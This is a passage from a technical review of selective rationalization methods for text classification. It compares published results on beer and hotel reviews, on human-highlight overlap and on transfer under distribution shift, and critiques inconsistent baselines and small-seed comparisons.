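N2R clearly outperforms RNP on appearance, by 6.2 points with a standard deviation of 2.1 for both methods. On smell it leads by only 2.9 points, and RNP's standard deviation was 10.4, so five runs are too few to establish that the averages differ. N2R does appear more stable on smell, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Adding the ordinary accuracy objective back to N2R raised its F1 to 75.2 on appearance and 71.3 on smell.

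Newer methods aren't always better. DAR, a 2023 method from Liu and colleagues, also trains the generator so that a second predictor, trained on full reviews and then kept fixed, can predict the correct label from the rationale. With rationales about as long as the highlights, DAR scored 79.8 on appearance, 74.4 on smell and 66.6 on palate. Its smell and palate scores are higher than any in the table, but neither 2025 paper includes it as a baseline.

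### Higher accuracy and lower overlap with BERT

Changing the encoder from a GRU to BERT tends to raise accuracy and lower overlap. Liu and colleagues trained RNP with BERT on the decorrelated appearance reviews and got 92.1% accuracy but an F1 of only 20.5. Its precision was 22.1%, barely above the 18.5% expected from random words. DAR with BERT had a lower accuracy, 89.9%, but an F1 of 72.8. This contrast between accuracy and overlap is even sharper than in the INVRAT experiment, although these reviews lack the strong correlations between aspects. DAR's result also shows that BERT can select well if training keeps the rationale close to the meaning of the full review.

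Nobody has fully explained why BERT does so badly with ordinary training. One suggestion is that a powerful predictor can detect tiny differences between selections, so it relies less on the meaning of the words. Another possibility is that BERT already recognizes sentiment in sentences about any aspect, which may give the generator a weaker training signal for selecting sentences about the right one. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* offers thin evidence for this, a single review for which a BERT classifier trained only on appearance correctly gave negative labels for smell and palate, while a GRU classifier labeled every aspect positive.

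INVRAT's advantage is also less consistent when the models use BERT. At 10% length, *Breaking Free from MMI* reports an F1 on appearance of 36.7 for INVRAT and 25.2 for RNP. On smell, INVRAT scores 33.2 and RNP 32.0, even though INVRAT's accuracy is six points higher.

### Swapping sentences between reviews

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) change the training data instead of the model. They first train an ordinary MMI model that selects one sentence per review. Then they replace that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, and flip the edited review's label. For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" might become "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic", labeled negative. They add the altered reviews to the originals, train a new model and repeat.

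Suppose taste and smell agree in 90% of the original reviews. If the first model always selects the smell sentence, they agree in only 10% of the altered reviews. When equal numbers of original and altered reviews are combined, the taste sentence no longer predicts the label. But if the first model usually selects the taste sentence, the same process removes the link between smell and the label. Plyler and Chi's analysis of a simplified case confirms that repetition helps only when the first model's error rate is below a threshold, and that each round makes the selection worse when the error rate is above it.

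Their results have the wide spread that this would predict. The table gives average precision and standard deviation over three runs.

| Aspect | First model | After one round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer palate | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
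| Hotel service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

Results for smell and location improved greatly and became more consistent. For palate and cleanliness, the spread after the last round suggests that some runs ended up selecting the right sentences and others did not, so the averages don't describe either kind of run well.

Annotators labelled whole sentences in the beer data, so a selected sentence is either about the aspect or not. A precision of 93.6% for smell means that the model chose a smell sentence in roughly 94 of 100 reviews. This isn't comparable to N2R's F1 of 68.7, because N2R selects individual words and F1 also penalizes it for the highlighted words it misses. The paper reports no accuracies alongside these figures, so we can't tell from them whether better selection also improved prediction.

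### Language models as selectors

Both 2025 papers by Liu's group also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. The researchers either prompted the model with two reviews and their labels and rationales, or fine-tuned it on labels without human highlights. The table compares Llama's F1 scores with those of FR with A2I at about 10% length, from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

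| Dataset | FR with A2I | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 57.7 | 15.7 | 60.2 |
| Beer smell | 66.9 | 20.6 | 59.8 |
| Beer palate | 62.6 | 16.4 | 50.4 |
| Hotel location | 57.3 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| Hotel service | 47.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.4 | 41.1 | 39.9 |

With two examples, Llama did no better on beer than random selection. Its precision for appearance was 15.4%, below the 18.5% expected from choosing words at random. In one case, Llama was asked to explain the appearance score but explained the review's positive tone instead, quoting phrases about the taste and the beer overall. It may have failed to identify which aspect it was supposed to judge. The same approach worked far better on hotels, so the answer format alone cannot explain the poor results on beer.

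The fine-tuned version of Llama is competitive, but it chose how many words to select, so a fair comparison has to match that length. Its precision and recall for appearance (86.3% and 46.2%) imply that it selected about 10% of the words. Compared with the rows at 10% length, Llama is slightly ahead on appearance and clearly behind on smell and palate. *Breaking Free from MMI* instead compares it with N2R at 15%, where N2R has the higher F1 score on appearance (72.7 against 60.2). But the highest possible F1 is about 89 at 15% length and 70 at 10%, so Llama came slightly closer to its maximum.

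On hotel service, fine-tuned Llama had a precision of 77.3% and seems to have selected about 6% of the words, half as many as FR with A2I. Someone who wants a short and reliable explanation might prefer Llama's rationales even if the F1 scores were equal.

The researchers did not report accuracies with these scores because about half of fine-tuned Llama's answers on some hotel data contained no clear label, and they decided that counting these as errors would be misleading. A language model that writes a label and a rationale also reads the whole review, so its rationale lacks the guarantee that comes from hiding the other words. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is also a poor guide to what current language models could do on this task.

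### Why many scores are not comparable

RNP's scores on beer appearance show how much depends on the set-up. Every row below is the same basic design on the same aspect.

| Training reviews | Encoder | Length | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correlated | GRU | 20 words | 12.3 |
| Decorrelated | GRU | 10% | 48.8 |
| Decorrelated | GRU | 15% | 66.5 |
| Decorrelated | GRU | 20% | 72.1 |
| Decorrelated | BERT | 16% | 20.5 |

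The data probably account for most of the difference between 12.3 and 72.1, since 20% of an average review is about 25 words, not much more than 20. Chang and colleagues also trained on fewer than a third as many reviews and required an unbroken chunk, while the later models can select scattered words. The labels differ slightly too, since a score of exactly 0.6 counts as positive in the 2023 paper, but Chang and colleagues leave such reviews out.

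Copied baselines are another source of confusion. Both 2025 papers by Liu's group take BERT results at 10% length from the same 2023 paper on a causal method called CR. For CR on appearance, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives an F1 of 28.0 and *Breaking Free from MMI* gives 39.0. The original may contain results for two settings, but a reader who sees only one of the later tables can't tell.

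The copied F1 scores also seem to follow a different formula. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, RNP with BERT has a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 28.7% on smell, which would give an F1 of 36.2, but the table lists 32.0. N2R's F1 exactly matches the value computed from its precision and recall. The copied scores are probably averages of each review's F1, which tend to be lower. This could account for about four points of N2R's 25.6-point lead over RNP, and for a larger share of any narrower lead over another method.

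Liu and colleagues chose DAR's model version by validation accuracy. For the baselines they reran themselves, they reported the version with the best F1 on the annotated test set, to make up for any settings they might have tuned badly. This makes DAR's lead over those baselines more convincing, but the baseline scores are too high to use as ordinary results elsewhere. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* seems to reuse some of them anyway. Its hotel results for Inter_RAT, another causal method, match those in the 2023 paper in every precision, recall, F1 and length.

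An evaluator with a new method should rerun RNP and at least one strong competitor on the same version of the data, with the same encoder, selection unit and rationale length. The evaluator should also choose the version of each model by the same rule, without looking at the highlights. Published scores are useful for checking the rerun. If RNP with a GRU scores far below 66 at 15% length on the decorrelated appearance reviews, the baseline was most likely badly tuned.

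## Reading the two scores together

After both tests, an evaluator knows how much accuracy a model lost under the shift and how far its rationales overlap with human highlights. Both figures need a reference point. For accuracy, it is the loss of a full-text model with the same architecture. For overlap, it is the range between random and perfect selection at the same rationale length:

$$\text{adjusted overlap}=\frac{F_1-F_{\text{chance}}}{F_{\max}-F_{\text{chance}}}$$

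Random selection scores 0 on this scale and perfect selection scores 1.

The evaluator might decide beforehand to call transfer good if the model loses at most three points more than the full-text model, and overlap high if the adjusted score is at least 0.5. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the evaluator needs more test data before interpreting a result close to either one.

### The four outcomes

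| Transfer | Overlap | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | The model selects the right words, or the shift left a wrong cue intact | Edit the suspected cue and see whether the selection changes |
| Good | Low | The highlights omit valid evidence, a wrong cue survived the shift, or the generator and predictor share a code | Ask people to guess the topic and label from the rationale |
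| Poor | High | The predictor misreads the right words, the selection misses a decisive word, or the labels have changed meaning | Give the predictor the human highlights |
| Poor | Low | The generator learned a spurious correlation, or it cannot find the evidence in unfamiliar text | Compare overlap on familiar and new texts |

When transfer is good and overlap is high, the main worry is a fault that both tests miss, such as a generator that bases its decision on the palate sentence but passes on words from the smell sentence. To check for this, the evaluator can rewrite the palate sentence, leave the smell sentence unchanged and run the model again. If the words the generator selects from the smell sentence change, the palate sentence was influencing its choice.

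Good transfer with low overlap has three common explanations, which the guessing test can separate. Correct guesses of both topic and label suggest valid evidence that the annotators didn't mark. A correct label with the wrong topic points to a correlated aspect that the shift was too mild to expose. Wrong guesses on both point to a shared code.

When transfer is poor but overlap is high, the predictor is more likely to be at fault. If the model mislabels 200 new reviews, the evaluator can rerun the predictor on the human highlights for those reviews. If it then labels 150 correctly, the generator was leaving out something important, perhaps a "not" just outside the selected span. If it still gets most of them wrong, the predictor may not handle the new vocabulary, or the new reviewers may score smell differently. The evaluator can then train a new predictor on highlights from the new domain.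 High accuracy would show that the highlighted words do predict the new labels and that the old predictor was at fault.

When both scores are poor, comparing the overlap on familiar and new reviews can help identify the cause. A generator that finds the smell sentence in familiar reviews but not in new ones struggles with unfamiliar text, and training on more varied reviews may fix this. If it misses the smell sentence in both, it probably learned to select the wrong words from the start. On the new reviews, accuracy of 90% where the smell and palate ratings agree and 30% where they disagree would suggest that it is selecting the palate sentence instead.

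### Tracing individual errors

The same checks work on single texts. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) applied them to two language models, GPT-4 (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024). They used 300 texts from each of five datasets with human highlights. In each prompt, they gave the model two worked examples per label and asked it to quote its evidence and then choose a label. The table gives the average F1 between GPT-4's quotes and the highlights.

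| Dataset | When the label was right | When the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that label errors and evidence errors are strongly related on most of the datasets, but the two largest gaps may be partly built into the scoring. A WikiAttack comment that isn't an attack has no highlights, so a model that wrongly calls it an attack and quotes something gets a precision of 0. GPT-4's wrong answers on WikiAttack had a precision of 0.18 but a recall of 0.92. This is hard to explain unless most of them were false alarms of this kind, with recall counted as perfect because there was nothing to find. SciFact's "no information" label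 could have the same effect.

Gemini's F1 scores are harder to interpret. On Evidence Inference, its average F1 for correct answers was 0.83, with an average precision of 0.63 and recall of 0.61. If all three averages covered the same texts, the average F1 could not exceed 0.62. The F1 average probably leaves out texts with no overlap, which would hide the worst evidence errors. When Gemini's label was wrong, precision and recall were both at least 0.20 lower, but F1 barely differed.

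The study is more useful for tracing the causes of errors. On HealthFC, GPT-4 made 55 label errors. In 40 of them, it had missed most of the highlighted evidence but chose the right label once the researchers supplied it, so these errors came from failing to select the evidence. On SciFact, GPT-4 made 50 errors. In 30 of them, its quotes had high recall, and it chose the right label once the researchers pointed out the highlighted evidence. Elbakian and Carton attribute these 30 errors to extra, confusing text that the model had quoted alongside the right evidence.

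They also deleted the highlighted evidence from the texts where the models had failed to quote it. On four of the five datasets, in 51% to 76% of these cases, GPT-4 was right both when the evidence was pointed out and when it was deleted. They infer that other valid evidence remained in the text, which would make low overlap less worrying. But GPT-4 may also have known the answer already, especially for health and science claims. Asking it about the claim without any document would distinguish these explanations.

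These comparisons are all between different texts given to the same model, on familiar kinds of data, so they don't show that a model with higher average overlap will transfer better. To test that, researchers have to change how much a model agrees with human highlights and measure how its accuracy changes on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Training models to agree with people

Explanation regularization makes this change during training, by penalizing a model when the words it relies on differ from human highlights. In ER-TEST, Joshi and colleagues measured how this affected transfer. Their models read the full text, and the loss for one text is

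$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Phi(\hat r,r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\hat r_t$ is the importance of word $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_t$ is 1 if the word is in the highlight and 0 otherwise. $\Phi$ measures how much $\hat r_t$ and $r_t$ disagree, and the experimenter sets its weight $\lambda$.

Joshi and colleagues tried three ways of scoring each word's importance. Input-times-gradient multiplies the word's numerical representation by the gradient of the output with respect to that representation. The attention method uses the attention weights in the model's last layer. UNIREX trains an additional component to score the words.

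Each extractor was combined with six alignment criteria, each a different choice of $\Phi$. Suppose a text reads "the beer smells great", the human highlight is "smells great", and the model's importance scores for the four words are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Criterion | Formula for a text of $n$ words | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $\frac1n\sum_t(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$ | 0.125 |
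| Mean absolute error | $\frac1n\sum_t\lvert\hat r_t-r_t\rvert$ | 0.300 |
| Huber loss | Half the mean squared error, if the mean absolute error is below 1 | 0.063 |
| Binary cross-entropy | $-\frac1n\sum_t r_t\log\hat r_t$ | 0.285 |
| KL divergence | $\frac1n\sum_t r_t\log(r_t/\hat r_t)$ | 0.285 |
| Order loss | Squared relative shortfall of each highlighted word below the top unhighlighted word | 0 |

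The order loss is 0 because both highlighted words outrank the other two. This loss is the most lenient criterion because it ignores the size of the differences.

Some of the six losses are nearly the same. When importance scores are between 0 and 1, the Huber loss is half the squared error. The printed formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence give the same value for any highlight of zeros and ones. The reported results for these two differ widely in places, so the code probably doesn't follow the printed formulas exactly.

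All the models were versions of BigBird, a language model that can process long texts. For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues trained on SST and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of long film reviews. For inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. They averaged each result over three seeds. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for inference.

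| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
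| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 73.28 | 44.23 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 69.05 | 40.94 |

Regularization barely changed accuracy on SST. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, SST accuracy fell from 94.22 to 94.11, while accuracy on Movies rose by 5.67 points. An evaluator who tested only on SST would have concluded that the highlights didn't help.

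But the choice of method matters a great deal. UNIREX did worse than no regularization in 16 of 24 comparisons (six criteria on four unseen datasets) and tied in one. Joshi and colleagues suggest this is because they didn't train UNIREX's scores to be faithful. The order loss with input-times-gradient gave the best result on MNLI but lowered accuracy on all three unseen sentiment datasets. All the sentiment models were about equally accurate on SST, so we can't use SST accuracy to choose between them.

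Results on contrast sets were similar for sentiment. On the edited IMDb reviews, consistency rose from 73.90% without regularization to 81.48% with input-times-gradient and absolute error. On a contrast set for inference, consistency ranged from about 12% to 19% across all models and was 16.84% without regularization.

### How large the gains are

Three seeds are too few for some of these comparisons. Without regularization, accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.79 points between runs, compared with 1.32 for input-times-gradient with absolute error. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.67-point gain extends from about 10 points worse to 22 points better. The gain on MNLI from 46.15 to 55.26 is more certain, with an interval from about 0 to 18 points. But it is the best of 18 combinations, so it probably overstates what a new run would achieve.

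The inference figures also probably contain a copying error. The baseline and five of the six input-times-gradient macro F1 scores on MNLI are identical, including their standard deviations, to the corresponding accuracies on the original texts of the inference contrast set. Anyone relying on the 9-point gain should rerun the experiment.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the sentiment experiment with the same kind of model, the absolute error criterion and 15 seeds. They reported macro F1 scores with standard deviations, and the gains were much smaller.

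| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 |
| Attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 |

The gain on Movies was 0.1 points with input-times-gradient, rather than 5.67. With attention it was 2.1 points, and the 95% interval still includes zero. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a few poor runs pulled down the average for models trained without regularization, so regularization seems to help largely by avoiding bad runs. This is useful to someone who can train only one model, but it differs from improving a typical model.

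Results on other tasks are mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention of four small language models to match highlights on 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version, about as often as expected if the training had no effect. Only about ten of these improvements were consistent across three runs, and five of those were for BERT.

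Their best evidence for transfer comes from a dataset for detecting whether a sentence contains an argument. Highlight training raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the training and test sentences covered different topics, but by only 1% when the topics were the same. The two models that read text strictly from left to right didn't benefit in either case. Highlights can apparently help under a shift, but a gain for one model is weak evidence that another will benefit.

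### Whether agreement causes the gains

Joshi and colleagues found that a generic list of sentiment words worked about as well for regularization as highlights of each text. They replaced the sentiment highlights with every word that appeared in two sentiment dictionaries, AFINN and SenticNet. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.83% with the word lists and 95.50% with individual highlights. On Amazon both scored 92.02%, and on Yelp the word lists were less than half a point behind. Consistency on the IMDb contrast set was slightly higher with the word lists, at 83.47%. If regularization helps because the model learns which words people consider decisive, careful highlights of each text should have worked better than the lists.

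This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a general hint to focus on sentiment words. But the comparison is weaker evidence against human highlights than it looks, because the SST highlights come from sentiment ratings of phrases and probably already resembled a sentiment dictionary. The word lists also did worse on most of the functional tests, where only one of the six methods using them beat the model without regularization.

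Accuracy also changed unevenly as Joshi and colleagues used more highlights. On Movies, it averaged 92.39 with highlights for a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.22 with 15%, 89.78 with 50%, and 95.50 with all of them. A steady rise would have been easier to attribute to the content of the highlights. This pattern looks more like variation between runs, perhaps combined with some benefit from an additional training objective.

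They also compared how long highlighting and labelling take. Crowd workers took about 141 seconds to label a sentence and 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour of highlighting improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But consistency on the IMDb contrast set rose only from 71.84% to 72.15%, and half an hour is enough to highlight only 16 sentences, which seems too few to teach a model which words matter in restaurant reviews.

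Ferreira and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly by checking whether regularized models relied more on the highlighted words. They scored agreement with the highlights on a scale where random ranking gets 50 and perfect ranking gets 100. Training the last layer's attention raised its agreement from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement measured with DecompX, an attribution method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network, was 58.5 before training and 58.4 after. The last layer had learned to attend to the highlighted words, but the computation behind the prediction stayed much the same.

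They then required the disagreement to fall almost as low as it can go:

$$\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is the average disagreement with the highlights, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $b$ is close to the lowest disagreement the model can reach when it is trained only to reduce that disagreement. One version measured word importance by attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all the layers. Its DecompX score rose to 76.9, so this model did rely more on the highlighted words. However, its F1 fell from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movies and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp. The F1 of a version that used input-times-gradient fell to 75.8 on Movies, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

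The rollout model lost 3.3 points on SST, more than on any of the unseen datasets, so the constraint seems to have made it a worse classifier in general. This isn't enough to conclude that agreement harms transfer. A milder constraint, or highlights that people had marked directly, might have given a better result. But the experiment undermines the usual explanation for the gains. The models that transferred slightly better hardly relied more on the highlighted words, and those that relied on them much more transferred worse. Agreement with highlights also didn't predict accuracy on the new data across training runs, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement on that same data.

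When Eilertsen and colleagues increased the weight on matching human highlights from 0 to 100, overlap on HateXplain rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while classification F1 stayed roughly stable. They trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to match the highlights and measured overlap from the same head, a setup in which Ferreira and colleagues would expect a cosmetic improvement. They also trained separate models for English and Portuguese and didn't test either on an unseen dataset, so the similar results in the two languages aren't evidence of transfer.

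Studies of free-text reasoning have less bearing on the question, although they often also use the word "rationale". Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a language model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of 18 tasks. Training on a mixture of tasks didn't change which of three test datasets benefited. The paper describes this as an out-of-distribution check, but one of the mixtures included data from all the tasks, so it isn't a test on an unseen dataset.

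There is even less evidence for select-then-predict models, because most of these experiments used models that read the full text. When Chen and colleagues trained select-then-predict models on human highlights, the models scored better on ordinary text but hardly better on text with distracting sentences. Overall, models that agree more closely with people sometimes transfer better, but there is little evidence that the agreement is the cause. An evaluator therefore can't use a high overlap score in place of a shift test.

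### Predicting transfer from explanations

Explanations may still help predict which model will transfer best, particularly if the evaluator knows which wrong words to look for. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with only ten labelled examples from the new domain. It measured how often a method could identify which of two models had higher accuracy on the full test set. The obvious method is to compare the models' accuracy on the ten examples.

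Singhal and colleagues instead measured how much importance a model gave to particular words. One of their datasets, PAWS, has sentence pairs that share almost all their words but differ in meaning, such as "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and the same question with "good" and "bad" swapped. A model that only counts shared words will classify them as paraphrases, so they scored each model by the average importance of the swapped words.

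The subsequence and clause tests both come from HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on simple inference rules. Most of the models are versions of the same network, trained with small amounts of data from the new domain added. For these models, the share of pairs ranked correctly was as follows.

| Test data | Accuracy on ten examples | Best importance score designed for the dataset | General-purpose scores |
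|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 56.6–74.3% |
| HANS, subsequences | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50.4–69.2% |
| HANS, clauses | 81.6% | 87.1% | 50.6–75.2% |

(For subsequences, the best score was a general-purpose one that happened to fit the known weakness, so the last column leaves it out.)

Only scores that suited a known weakness beat accuracy on ten examples. The researchers also knew how each test set worked. Without that knowledge, someone facing a new domain couldn't tell beforehand which score to trust.

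The method was less reliable for comparing different kinds of networks. In one PAWS comparison between RoBERTa and ELECTRA, choosing by one importance score gave the better model 99.8% of the time, while choosing by another gave the worse model every time. The scores reflected a stable difference between the two networks, but this difference had no fixed relation to how well they transferred.

For rationales, this suggests counting suspect words as well as highlighted ones. If an evaluator worries that a smell model uses the palate sentence, the share of its rationale that lies in palate sentences is more direct evidence of this than a low F1, which could also result from incomplete highlights. Labelling a few dozen new reviews would also help, since even ten examples are enough to rank models quite well when their accuracies are far apart.

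### Whether overlap is a fair measure

Dai and Goebel object to using overlap at all as an objective measure. They imagine a model that predicts cancer from radiology reports and, because of a bias in the training data, selects the hospital's name as its rationale. A doctor would have marked the symptoms, so the overlap is zero. Yet the rationale accurately shows what the model learned, and a reader can see from it that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. Overlap also penalizes a model for finding a real pattern that people don't know about. Dai and Goebel would instead measure accuracy while limiting the share of the input that the model may select, which needs no annotators.

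The objection is right about the explanation. If the model used the hospital name, the rationale should contain it, and a method that showed the symptoms instead would be misleading. But an evaluator usually wants to judge the model too, and the low overlap helps reveal that it has learned something a doctor would reject.

In this example, accuracy at a fixed length can favor a model that relies on the bias its rationale was supposed to reveal. Suppose the hospital name correctly predicts the diagnosis in 95% of reports, because one hospital specializes in cancer, and the described findings correctly predict it in 88%. If the length limit allows only one of them, the model that selects the hospital name scores seven points higher. On new reports where half the patients at each hospital have cancer, that model scores 50%, while the model that selects the findings still scores 88%.

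A length limit also restricts only the number of words selected, so the choice of words can still reveal a lot. One predictor reached about 95% training accuracy on random fragments, which shows that a model can be accurate even when the selected text carries little meaning. On the beer reviews, some models had similar accuracy but very different overlap with human highlights. Dai and Goebel accept that the two parts of a select-then-predict model can communicate covertly, and they call usability studies with people a valuable step.

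Dai and Goebel's own results show why a second measure would help. They trained small models to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one. On IMDb, a small BERT model that selected about 10% of the words reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 88.1% without a teacher and 88.9% for a small classifier that read the whole review. They suggest that the teacher passed on strongly predictive rationales. The full-text classifier had no teacher, however, so some of the advantage may come from imitating the larger model's predictions. The student's generator may also have learned a code from the teacher's selections. Dai and Goebel argue that imitation makes arbitrary codes less likely, but a student could copy a code that the teacher already used. Accuracy can't show whether this happened, but overlap with human highlights or a guessing test could help.

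The two scores disagree much less if the evaluator measures accuracy on shifted data with the rationale length fixed. The hospital name then loses its advantage, and a newly discovered pattern can still score well if it holds elsewhere. This test doesn't detect a code that the generator bases on the right evidence, so detecting one still requires a check that involves people or an attack on the predictor.

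### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Accuracy at a fixed rationale length, preferably on data from several sources, suits research that looks for unknown patterns. Annotators can only mark reasons they already know, so a successful search should produce low overlap with their highlights. This measure also suits tasks where people can't say what makes the label true.

If a model will be used on new products, writers or hospitals, its accuracy under a realistic shift should matter most. Overlap with human highlights is then mainly useful for diagnosing a failure or choosing between models that transfer equally well.

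Overlap matters more when a person will check each prediction, because a rationale is of little use to reviewers who can't interpret it. But a single average can be misleading, because low overlap can help a reviewer notice a wrong prediction and high overlap can hide the error. Elbakian and Carton describe an automated moderator that removes a comment praising a barbecue restaurant because it contains a swear word. If the system quotes the whole sentence, a reviewer can see the mistake immediately.

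It is better to report overlap separately for right and wrong predictions. On MultiRC, GPT-4's quotes had an F1 of 0.71 when its answer was right and 0.59 when it was wrong, so a reader would often have seen reasonable evidence next to a wrong answer. A larger gap would make the quotes more useful as a warning of wrong answers, provided the gap didn't come from texts with nothing to highlight.

To audit training data, an evaluator needs the cases where the two measures disagree. The evaluator can collect reviews that the model labels correctly from words no annotator highlighted, and sort them by those words. If "yellow" or a hospital name appears hundreds of times, the next step is to test whether it still predicts the label in other data. If it does, annotators may have overlooked a real clue; otherwise, the training data need correcting.
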